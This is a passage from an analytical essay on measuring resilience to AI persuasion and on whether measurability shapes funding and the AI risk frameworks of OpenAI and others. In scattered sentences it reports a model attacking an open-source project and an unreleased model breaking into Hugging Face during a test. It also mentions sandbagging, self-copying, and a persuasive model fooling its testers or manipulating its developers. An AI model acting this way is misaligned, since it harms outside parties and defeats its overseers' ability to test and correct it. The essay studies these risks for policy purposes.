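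The timing data are too pessimistic in one respect, because ordinary users often reply with a correction before a Community Note appears (*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, 2025).

*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 posts that had public notes with a similar number whose notes never became public. The corrected users did not later post noticeably less misleading material. Fast corrections may limit the damage from one falsehood without reducing how many the same users post later.

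Another approach rates how far a whole campaign spreads. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020. Its lowest category covers campaigns that stay within one community on one platform. Higher categories cover campaigns that reach several platforms, then mainstream news, then celebrities or politicians. The top category covers those that provoke a policy response or a call to violence. OpenAI used the scale in its first report on influence operations, in May 2024, and placed no campaign above the second category.

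The scale is quick to apply, and it rightly gives a low rating to a campaign whose thousands of bots interact only with one another. But it measures spread rather than belief, so a widely heard story that nobody believes could rate highly. An alert government that responds in public might even push a campaign into the top category. Investigators can rate only the campaigns they find, and a company that rates campaigns on its own service has an interest in low ratings.

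Independent checks are getting harder. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck data centers of the Russian technology company Yandex, many people claimed that Russian propaganda bots had gone quiet. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that much of the evidence was anecdotes about how social media felt. One chart was real, but it showed a fall in automated internet traffic in general. Researchers with full access to platform data might have settled the question quickly. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), from Indiana University's social media observatory, describes growing barriers to such access.

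### Rehearsing a crisis

Bank regulators run stress tests, in which they imagine a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would survive it. Governments can test resilience to manipulation in a similar way. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security held a national exercise for election officials, Tabletop the Vote, whose scenarios included manipulation of news and social media.

Most such exercises are designed to teach rather than to score anyone, but organizers could easily record how many hours pass before an agency notices a false rumor, how many pass before it publishes an accurate statement, and how many other agencies contradict that statement. In a second round, they could check whether officials who made a bad decision reversed it when better evidence arrived. That would test recovery, which headline quizzes and account prices do not measure. Such an exercise could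 expose failures like officials' delay before the 2024 riots in Britain.

A test can overstate resilience if its scenario is too easy. Ireland's two biggest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A ministry that writes its own disinformation exercise has an incentive to choose a crisis it can handle. People also behave differently when they know it's a drill.

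Unannounced tests avoid that problem. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many click. Mythos 5's attack on an open-source project was an accidental test of this sort, and the project passed. It also illustrates why few people would want a government to run such tests on purpose, since nobody targeted had agreed to take part.

### Repeating persuasion trials on a standing panel

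Researchers could measure resilience by repeating AI persuasion experiments on the same representative panel every six months. Each time, half the panel would discuss an issue with a persuasive AI and the other half would have a neutral chat. Researchers would compare the two groups' views immediately afterward to measure resistance, and again some weeks later to see how much of the effect had worn off.

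Such a panel could work with 5,000 people, 2,500 in each half. If their answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points for the AI's effect and about 2 points for a change in that effect between two rounds. A fall from 13 points to 10 would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

Interpreting the change would be harder, because the AI would improve between rounds. If the effect rose from 10 points to 13, people might have become more gullible or the model might have become more persuasive. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping one old model in every round, with its instructions unchanged. Any change in the old model's effect would come from the people or their circumstances, and the difference between the old model's effect and the newest one's would measure how much more persuasive AI had become. Panel members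 might also become warier with practice, so each round would need some new recruits for comparison.

Nobody appears to have run a national panel like this. Hackenburg and colleagues came close when they questioned their participants again months later. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested how long the effect of protective training lasts in American samples matched by age and gender, and found that reminders prolonged it. Both studies followed up a single experiment rather than tracking a country.

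Replacing the panel with AI models that imitate citizens would be cheaper but unreliable. Guo and colleagues gave their briefing on persuasion strategies to a language model that answered as simulated Americans. The gap between its ratings of true and false claims grew by 1.29 points, more than five times the 0.23 they found in real people. A government that relied on simulated citizens could have greatly overestimated how well its training worked.

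The panel would also be politically delicate, because few voters would like their government to pay for an AI that changes minds about immigration, even for an hour and with an explanation afterward. A university or an independent statistics office could run it instead, using topics such as household products or obscure planning rules. These topics would be safer but less informative, because people may resist persuasion about them less than persuasion about politics.

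### Looking for hidden dependence

All these measures could miss a society whose institutions seem independent but fail together. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, cites the 2002 intelligence failure over Iraq. Sixteen American agencies seemed to be checking whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but many of their claims came from the same few sources. An informant known as Curveball supplied most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons laboratories.

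Hallgren suggests an "independence score" for each report, based on how much of its content comes from unique sources and how much from shared ones. Voters who all ask the same AI depend on it completely, but a standard formula from statistics also covers partial dependence. If *n* equally good sources make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

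effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Sixteen agencies with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to four independent agencies, and with a correlation of 0.5, to fewer than two. If ministries, newspapers and universities began to consult similar AI models, the correlation could rise a great deal without any visible change in the number of institutions.

Hallgren describes three other ways collective judgment can fail. Somebody may control the infrastructure through which information flows without censoring any message, some groups may become so much more capable than others that the two can no longer follow each other's reasoning, and a field may become so good at working within one framework that it stops questioning it. These are harder to quantify. Even the independence score is only an idea so far, because the draft marks the calculation for Iraq as still to be done.

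The draft acknowledges two obstacles. Shared assumptions usually aren't visible, unlike citations and communication, and agreement can mean that everyone is right or that everyone has copied the same mistake. Part of the first problem looks solvable. Researchers could put the same factual questions to many institutions, wait for the answers to become known, and see which institutions were wrong together. If two institutions are each wrong 10 percent of the time and err independently, they should both be wrong on about 1 percent of questions. If they are both wrong on 6 percent, their errors are connected. An institution could still game a citation-based score by listing many sources that all repeat the same original.

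### Five tests for the measures themselves

The table compares the proposals on whether they measure recovery as well as resistance, predict anything, show change within a funding cycle of about two years, are hard to game, and would be acceptable for a government to collect. The last column lists trials at national scale.

| Proposal | Recovery | Prediction | Reacts in two years | How to game it | Acceptable for governments | National trials |
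|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline quizzes | Only if repeated | Scores on similar quizzes | Yes | Drill known headlines | If outsiders choose the headlines | US, UK, Italy |
| PISA 2029 | No | Unknown | No | Teach to the test | Yes | Planned in over 90 countries and economies |
| Fake account prices | No | Unknown | Yes, daily | Restrict phone numbers | Yes | 197 countries |
| Speed and reach of corrections | Partly | Fewer reposts | Yes | Correct the easiest posts | Better left to outsiders | Across X, not country by country |
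| Campaign-spread scales | No | Unknown | Yes | Grade leniently | If outsiders do the grading | Individual campaigns only |
| Crisis exercises | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Write an easy scenario | Yes, if announced | US |
| Panel trials | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Coach panel members | Doubtful on political topics | None known |
| Independence scores | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown | Cite copies as separate sources | If limited to institutions | None known |

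Governments already accept some direct testing. The UK Cabinet Office helped pay for the fake account index, and dozens of countries volunteer for PISA. The measures that governments accept most easily tend to provide little information about recovery, though crisis exercises are an exception.

The column on prediction is the weakest, and researchers could improve it with existing measures. Before an election, they could give headline quizzes and persuasion trials to matched samples in, say, 20 regions. After the vote, they could check where people had come to believe the false stories that circulated. Regions differ in other ways, and 20 is a small number, so data from one election would be weak evidence. Data from several elections would begin to show whether low scores predict belief in false stories outside the test.

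## How measurability can steer spending

Better measures of resilience to persuasion would change budgets only if the lack of them is part of what keeps spending low. The premise that decision-makers favor what they can count implies that a trusted measure would increase spending on resilience even if nothing else changed. Nobody has tested this experimentally, but economists, political scientists and psychologists have studied three ways measurability could influence spending. People may crowd into a project because they already know its value. Organizations may reward staff for measurable work, which leads staff to neglect the rest. Voters and donors may favor whatever they can see or easily judge.

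Decent evidence supports all three, though none of it comes from AI funders. Each works only under conditions that AI risk spending partly meets.

### How a good-enough project crowds out a better one

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of the effect in which accurate data can leave rational people worse off.

Several people choose among projects in two rounds. They know how common good projects are, but not which ones are good. In the first round they pick in turn, seeing the earlier picks. Everyone then learns the value of every project tried, and they all pick again. Each person earns the value of their pick in both rounds, and sharing a project doesn't reduce what anyone gets from it.

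In an example with five people and five projects, each project has a 60 percent chance of being worth 0, a 30 percent chance of being worth 4 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 10. A project of unknown value is therefore worth 2.2 on average.

If nobody knows anything at the start, the five people may as well try different projects. They earn 2.2 each on average, and by the end of the round they have seen all five. The chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The chance that all five are worthless is 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, and in the remaining 51 percent of cases the best is worth 4. Everyone takes the best one in the second round:

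expected total = 2.2 + (0.41 × 10) + (0.51 × 4) ≈ 8.35

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 4. Anyone who tries an unknown project gives up an average of 1.8 in the first round (4 − 2.2) for a 10 percent chance of finding a 10. Finding one would earn them 6 more in the second round, so the average gain is 0.6. Because the loss is larger than the gain, everyone takes the known project twice and earns 8. Earnings fall only slightly, from 8.35 to 8, but the chance of finding a 10 falls from 41 percent to zero.

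The trouble comes from free riding, since a 10 would benefit all five people. A search that is worth 0.6 to the person who makes it is worth 3 to the group, which is more than the 1.8 lost by searching. If four people tried the unknown projects while the fifth took the 4, they would average about 8.62, more than in either of the other cases, but each of them would rather be the fifth person. A single funder who paid for all five choices and collected all the benefits would order the search.

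For the data to do harm, the known project must also have a middling value, which with these probabilities means between 2.5 and about 4.3. If the value were 2, people would search anyway, and if it were 5, choosing the known project twice would beat a blind search.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people in Vienna, who played in groups of five and looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60 percent chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20 percent chance of a ruby and a 20 percent chance of a diamond, the most valuable. When the experimenters revealed a ruby at the start, groups earned about 5 percent less than when they revealed nothing, and were 56 percent less likely to find a diamond if there was one. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference. The harm also depended on how many players could profit from the same mountain. When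 the limit was three, the loss of earnings disappeared, though groups still searched less. When it was one, revealing the ruby had no significant effect.

The paper then looks for the same pattern in research on the genes behind human diseases. A 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. Researchers pursued that link for years, but the real cause was a different gene that nobody identified until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, were weak, so researchers searched more widely. They found the cause eight years earlier, in 1991, even though the two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

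Across thousands of diseases, those with a middling lead by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough afterward than those with only weak leads, and a middling lead delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. (Those are the paper's headline figures. The basic comparison in its results section gives 11 points and 1.7 years.)

Diseases with middling leads might differ from the others in some way that makes breakthroughs rarer. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues relied on scientists' tendency to start with genes that humans share with laboratory mice, because experiments on them are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these shared genes happen to be middling leads, so researchers are more likely to find a middling lead early. Those diseases, too, had fewer breakthroughs and longer delays. Some of them may have no better gene to find, but the delay also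 appeared among diseases for which researchers had found a strong one by 2019. The evidence for the effect is fairly persuasive, at least in fields with few researchers. In the most crowded fields, a middling lead made no significant difference to the chance of a breakthrough.

It is less clear how much of this applies to AI risk. In the model and the gem game, the data show what a project is worth, and the paper calls its data "unbiased and directly payoff-relevant". A count of DNA orders screened measures only an output. Someone who knows that 69 suppliers screen their orders doesn't know whether screening is a 0, a 4 or a 10. The model therefore describes funders of chokepoint defenses only if they mistake the output for the value, and nobody in the model makes that mistake.

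That mistake could add to the damage. If the five people had been wrong about the project worth 4, they would have found out when they collected their first earnings. A funder of DNA screening can't discover a mistake this way, because nobody can observe the attacks that screening prevents.

The model's argument for exploring also assumes that trying a project reveals its value to everyone. A foundation that pays for a media literacy course and only counts the lessons doesn't learn whether the course worked. The argument therefore gives much stronger support to trials that test whether pupils have become harder to fool than to simply paying for more courses.

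Whether measurability steers spending also depends on how crowded the countable work already is. If each extra dollar for screening does less good than the last, funders have a reason to look elsewhere, as players did when only a few could share a mountain. DNA synthesis security is probably some way from that point, because so few people work on it full-time.

### Paying for one task out of two

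Free riding between funders is only one possible cause. Measurement can also distort choices inside a single organization, through the way it rewards its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought that teachers would work harder. Opponents thought that they would drill pupils in whatever the tests covered and drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing. (In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught having given pupils the answers to a state test, to improve her own performance rating.)

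Their model also applies to a program officer at a foundation who divides effort between DNA screening, *t*₁, and resilience to persuasion, *t*₂. The foundation sees a count that reflects the screening work plus random noise, but it has no measure of the persuasion work. It pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of the count. The officer finds some effort rewarding in itself and will do a certain amount of both tasks without a bonus.

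Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the foundation of a little more effort on screening and on persuasion, and let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be what that effort costs the officer. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring. *C*₁₂ describes how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and it is positive when the two compete for the officer's time. The best reward follows in three steps:

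1. The officer works on each task until a little more effort costs as much as it pays. So *C*₁ = α for screening, and *C*₂ = 0 for persuasion, which earns no reward.
2. If the foundation raises α slightly, the officer does more screening. Persuasion work then becomes more costly, and the officer cuts it by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ for each unit of screening added. Allowing for that cut, screening effort rises by 1/(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂) for each unit of α.
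3. Each added unit of screening is worth *B*₁, costs the officer α in effort, and loses persuasion work worth *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. A higher α also makes the officer's pay less predictable. The cost of this extra risk is *r*σ²α, where *r* is the officer's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the count.

The foundation should raise α until the net gain equals the cost of the added risk, which gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

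α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

Suppose the count is perfectly accurate, so σ² is zero and the denominator is 1. Suppose also that each unit of screening effort is worth 1 and takes half a unit of effort away from persuasion. The foundation should then set the reward for the count at 1 if persuasion work is worthless, 0.5 if it is worth as much as screening, and zero if it is worth twice as much. Noise in the count lowers the right reward further. With *r*σ², *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ all equal to 1, the 0.5 falls to about 0.29.

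Counting screening more accurately can't solve this problem, because accuracy affects only the denominator. The numerator depends on how much the neglected task matters and how strongly the two tasks compete. If the tasks helped each other instead, *C*₁₂ would be negative and the reward should be stronger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the best contract has no bonus. A homeowner can easily measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, a fixed payment is best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This again assumes that people will do some careful work without a bonus.

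However, employers who follow the theory's advice avoid this distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom think that many do, which would help explain why bonuses are so much rarer than simpler theories predict. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profits, while franchisees running very similar restaurants paid at most 10 percent of their sales in royalties and kept the rest. Weakening the managers' incentives protects things that are hard to measure, such as the restaurant's long-term value. So measurability distorts spending only where somebody rewards countable results too strongly, as a board might by renewing only the grants that come with good numbers.

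Their model also suggests a remedy, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong rewards and the other tasks to someone else on a flat salary. A foundation could judge its screening team on coverage and set no such targets for its persuasion team. That would protect the persuasion team's time but not its budget. Somebody still has to divide the money between the teams, and if the board judges that person by counts, they will have the same incentive to favor measurable work.

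### Government agencies and foreign aid

Government agencies seldom pay bonuses for output, but their budgets and reputations can depend on it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs (in which he included the staff's daily work) and their outcomes. The American examples below come from *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) by Andrew Natsios, who studied under Wilson and later ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

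| Type of agency | Outputs observable | Outcomes observable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Craft | No | Yes | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Coping | No | No | Police departments, school systems |

DNA screening is a procedural task because a company can log every order but can't observe the attacks it prevents. Media literacy lessons can also be counted, but a head teacher can't easily see what happens in each one, which makes schools coping organizations. On this view, resilience to persuasion is harder to manage than screening, even when both have countable outputs and invisible outcomes.

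Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied the grid to New Zealand's social ministry and found that some tasks don't fit neatly into one category. Paying pensions is routine, for instance, but preventing pension fraud takes discretion that is hard to observe. Wilson had advised using the grid "with caution".

Wilson warned that managers of production agencies may give most of their attention to the results they can easily measure. *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) describes how police forces, which can't measure public order directly, look for a substitute and nearly always end up with a measure of process, such as response times or arrest rates, which may have no connection with how safe a city is. Wilson thought police should study one neighborhood rather than seek better citywide statistics, which he didn't think would help. They would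 count things like brawls and drug dealers before and after they intervene, and ask residents whether they have noticed a change. The equivalent for resilience to persuasion would be a trial in a few schools or towns, a more modest aim than a national score.

Researchers have used Wilson's grid much more than they have tested it. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, classified more than 20,000 objectives of US federal agencies by whether the agency's own work could be credited with achieving them. They found, as Wilson had predicted, that political control reduced performance in agencies with observable outcomes. This supports using the grid to decide who should run an agency, but it doesn't show whether money flows to agencies whose work is easy to observe.

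Natsios argues that measurability steers foreign aid toward the least transformational programs, because they are the easiest to measure and the most transformational are the hardest. Vaccinations are easy to count, while building a health ministry that can vaccinate children by itself takes many years. Natsios blames the "Obsessive Measurement Disorder" of auditors, budget officials and congressional committees. Health rose from about 6 percent of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. In 2009, the rule of law and good governance received 8 percent, or 4 percent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. USAID officers considered scholarships their most successful kind of program, but the agency, which had granted 17,000 to 18,000 in the 1980s, was awarding fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010.

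One of Natsios's stories suggests that measurable results can protect a program from criticism. Herbert Beckington, USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, attacked long-term development projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. Natsios ran disaster relief for part of that time, often in war zones where it was hard to account for the money, and expected the same treatment but never received it. Natsios later attributed this largely to the popularity of relief programs, which saved lives quickly and visibly and had results that anyone could measure. An official who expects an audit may therefore choose countable work even without believing that it does more good.

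This account comes from an experienced insider with a grievance, and the budget figures have other explanations, several of which Natsios also gives. Environmental groups and American farmers oppose farm aid, and programs for better government threaten powerful people in recipient countries, while health aid has no comparable opponents. Health aid may also have grown because it saves a lot of lives.

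That last possibility limits what we can infer about chokepoints from the aid story. Health programs often have measurable outcomes, such as deaths and infections, and favoring those is much easier to defend than favoring outputs such as the number of DNA orders screened.

Natsios's essay also contains evidence that some neglected programs were measurable but slow to show results. A study of USAID's democracy programs from 1985 to 2005 found a significant positive effect on standard ratings of democracy, often several years after the money was spent. In 2001, USAID's health staff predicted that a new network of Afghan clinics would take six or seven years to show results. By 2008, mortality among children under five had fallen by 26 percent. A funder who wants results within two years would turn down both, however good the measurements were. If resilience to persuasion also takes years to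 build, such a funder would turn down programs that build it, even with a perfect index to measure it.

### Disasters that voters never see

Elected officials answer to voters, who may not reward prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. On average, they didn't respond to preparedness spending, such as flood protection. Yet a dollar of preparedness saved more than $7 in damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

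Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, though they didn't test these against each other. Two concern what voters can observe. The benefits of preparedness are hard to see, and nobody knows how bad a flood would have been without a levee. The other reasons would apply even if the benefits were perfectly measurable. Relief often goes straight to individuals while a levee protects everyone, the disaster may come after the president has left office, and voters may care more about the present.

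Later research has challenged the idea that voters don't want preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median person gave 48 percent to preparedness. By all estimates, the federal government spends at least twice as much on relief as on preparedness, and Bechtel and Mannino put the figure at about thirty times as much. Having lived through a disaster made no reliable difference to people's answers, but patient people gave more to preparedness.

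Bechtel and Mannino also told some participants that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those participants gave preparedness about $5 million more, or about five percentage points of the budget. This is some of the most direct evidence that a figure for effectiveness can change how people allocate money, but the effect was measured in a survey, right after people had read an extremely favorable figure. A campaign for DNA screening could cite an estimated return on the money, but nobody has a comparable figure for resilience to persuasion.

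Politicians may have misread what the public wants spent on disasters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. But legislators were more willing to fund relief than preparedness, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on that research. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report that people who learned what their state was spending on preparedness and relief thought it should spend about six times as much on each. They also report that legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

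In two large national surveys by Gilens and colleagues, most people preferred disaster prevention to relief, even when it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and they favored hypothetical candidates who had spent money on prevention. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures, which suggests that support isn't limited to surveys, where it is easy to express.

The simplest way to reconcile this with Healy and Malhotra's result is that voters rarely hear about preparedness. They decide directly on a flood barrier when it is on the ballot, but they don't notice a county's preparedness budget until there is a flood. Gilens and colleagues offer a similar explanation: relief gets publicity because it follows a newsworthy event, and officials who think nobody cares about prevention have little reason to advertise it. If so, voters would reward prevention they knew about.

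For AI, chokepoint controls and resilience to persuasion are both preparedness, not relief. Relief would mean treating patients after an engineered epidemic or compensating people whom an AI had defrauded. If voters overlook preparedness, they will overlook both DNA screening and media literacy. Electoral pressure favors chokepoints only where the public can see their outputs, which is different from being able to count them. A ban on chip exports makes headlines, but a refused DNA order appears in a company log that almost nobody reads. Parents can hear about a lesson on manipulation from their children.

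If voters were steering the money, chip controls and school lessons should be well funded and DNA screening should be poorly funded. If officials and funders were following whatever they could count, screening should be well funded too. Spending records could therefore help to tell the two explanations apart.

### What donors find easy to judge

Donors don't face elections, but they may still give too much weight to whatever is easy to judge. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the intact dictionary, while people who saw both offered more for the bigger one. Without a second dictionary for comparison, people could still tell that a torn cover was a defect, but few would have known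 whether 10,000 entries was a lot.

In *The Evaluability Bias in Charitable Giving* (2014), Lucius Caviola and colleagues found the same reversal. People who looked at a single charity gave more if it spent little on administration, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar. When they could compare two charities, they based their donations on lives saved. The participants seem to have cared most about saving lives, but they couldn't tell from one number whether a charity was good at it. They also put some value on low administrative costs for their own sake, so the bias explains only part of their preference for charities with low costs.

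A percentage is easy to judge because it has an obvious best and worst value. In one of the four studies, people found administrative costs easier to evaluate as a ratio. The share of DNA suppliers that screen is also a percentage, so most readers can tell that 10 percent is bad and 80 percent is much better. A rise in discernment of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale means little to anyone who doesn't know the research.

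These experiments tested members of the public, and professional grantmakers may do better. But a foundation that considers proposals one at a time is like the people who saw only one dictionary. Comparing a screening grant with a resilience grant might help. However, donors in the experiments knew the lives saved per dollar for both charities, and these two grants have no such figure in common. Somebody would first have to estimate how much each grant reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Without those estimates, comparing the proposals might only make the screening figures look clearer.

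## Whether measurability has steered AI safety frameworks and funding

Measurability has probably had some influence on which AI risks companies and funders act on, but the written record does not show that it was the main one. OpenAI made measurability an explicit condition for tracking a risk, and at the same time stopped testing its models for persuasion before release. Yet it kept several other risks that it could not measure well, and Google DeepMind, which faced the same difficulties, added manipulation to its own list. Large funders seldom cite measurability as a reason for their choices. The US government cut its work against disinformation in 2025 on free-speech grounds.

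### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release or to keep training. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion as well as cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model would have reached the top risk level for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion. The company now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five conditions:

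1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have done the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

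OpenAI's rules forbid releasing a model that reaches the "High" level for a tracked risk without adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those limits can't block a model's release, although they let OpenAI stop customers it catches breaking them.

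OpenAI had already been measuring persuasion, so persuasion did not clearly fail the second condition. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion, after experiments on how far the model's articles and conversations shifted people's political opinions. Those tests may not have tracked severe harm closely enough to satisfy the new condition, but OpenAI did not say so.

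OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons is better evidence, because in that case the company did cite a measurement problem. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a second list, of "research categories", saying that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The list covers capabilities that fall short of the five conditions but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI wrote that some of them need more work "before they can be rigorously measured", and it committed to developing the tests. The list also includes sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

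Persuasion is not on the research list either. If OpenAI's only objection had been that persuasion is hard to measure, the research list was the natural place for it. (A trace of it remains there. OpenAI's definition of "long-range autonomy", another research category, covers a model that carries out an attack by itself and deceives people along the way where necessary.)

OpenAI gave two reasons of its own: persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and many of the problems need society-wide solutions. As its contribution, the company cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops labels recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state bills on such labels in Florida and California. A label could expose a fake video of a politician, but it would do little for someone whom a chatbot talks into a bad decision, since that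 person may already know that the words come from an AI. OpenAI's second reason also implies relying on the diffuse defenses that, if the streetlight argument is right, nobody is funding.

### Reversible harm

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds that only the framework's last condition would technically exclude persuasion. It requires that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, a requirement Meta had proposed first. Mowshowitz agrees that a company can reasonably give less attention to harm that people can repair afterwards, but objects that persuasion may prevent the repair. People will not want to undo what an AI has convinced them of, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince its testers that it was harmless.

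This reading is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and persuasion might have failed the framework's other conditions even if OpenAI had a perfect test for it. OpenAI pointed to severity. The requirement that a harm be "net new" is also hard for persuasion to meet, because governments ran mass propaganda campaigns long before 2021.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of persuasion fade, which supports the idea that ordinary persuasion is reversible. But this doesn't resolve Mowshowitz's main worry, which is about models far more persuasive than the ones they studied.

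Several informed people thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong that is otherwise quite critical of the company, approves of the decision. It expresses some worry about manipulation and deception by AI models, but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. This is a judgment about how dangerous persuasion is, not how measurable it is.

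*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who gives the clearest statement of the measurability argument. The researcher found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, adding that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk that AI will help with a chemical attack or a hack. At least one specialist therefore thinks that poor measurability is a reason to leave persuasion out of tests, but the quote isn't evidence of what OpenAI's managers were thinking.

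### The missing tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. It covers four kinds of risk, this time including manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations and interference in elections. For the other three risks, it uses tiers of increasing danger to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

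| Risk | Tiers | Does OpenAI estimate severity and probability? | How settled the approach is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 3 | Yes | "Measurable thresholds" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | Yes | Established for biology and chemistry; research continues on the rest |
| Loss of control over AI | 3 | Yes | Mostly "exploratory" |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No | "Exploratory" |

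This document supports the streetlight argument better than the 2025 one. OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. Severity is also a weaker justification here, because the threshold is much lower. A risk counts as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

Even so, the table shows that the difficulty of measuring manipulation can't fully explain why OpenAI wrote no tiers for it. OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control, although it calls most of them exploratory too and warns that they may change substantially. The top tier describes a model with "nuanced situational awareness" that nobody can reliably monitor. That is no easier to measure than a shift in opinion on a 100-point scale. OpenAI could have written provisional tiers for manipulation in the same way.

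OpenAI also calls manipulation a new area of systemic risk, which is odd because the company began tracking persuasion in 2023. Its stronger reason is that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because their harm depends on who runs them, how many accounts they have and who is listening, and testing the model can't detect any of these. The argument is much weaker for a misaligned model that manipulates its own developers, since those developers do the monitoring.

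The older Preparedness Framework still applies. When OpenAI (2026) published the new framework, it described the older one as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to fit such models, but gave no date and did not mention persuasion.

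The revision does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, declared Astra the company's first model at the Critical level and still linked to the April 2025 version of the rules. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its practices with sections on sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring.

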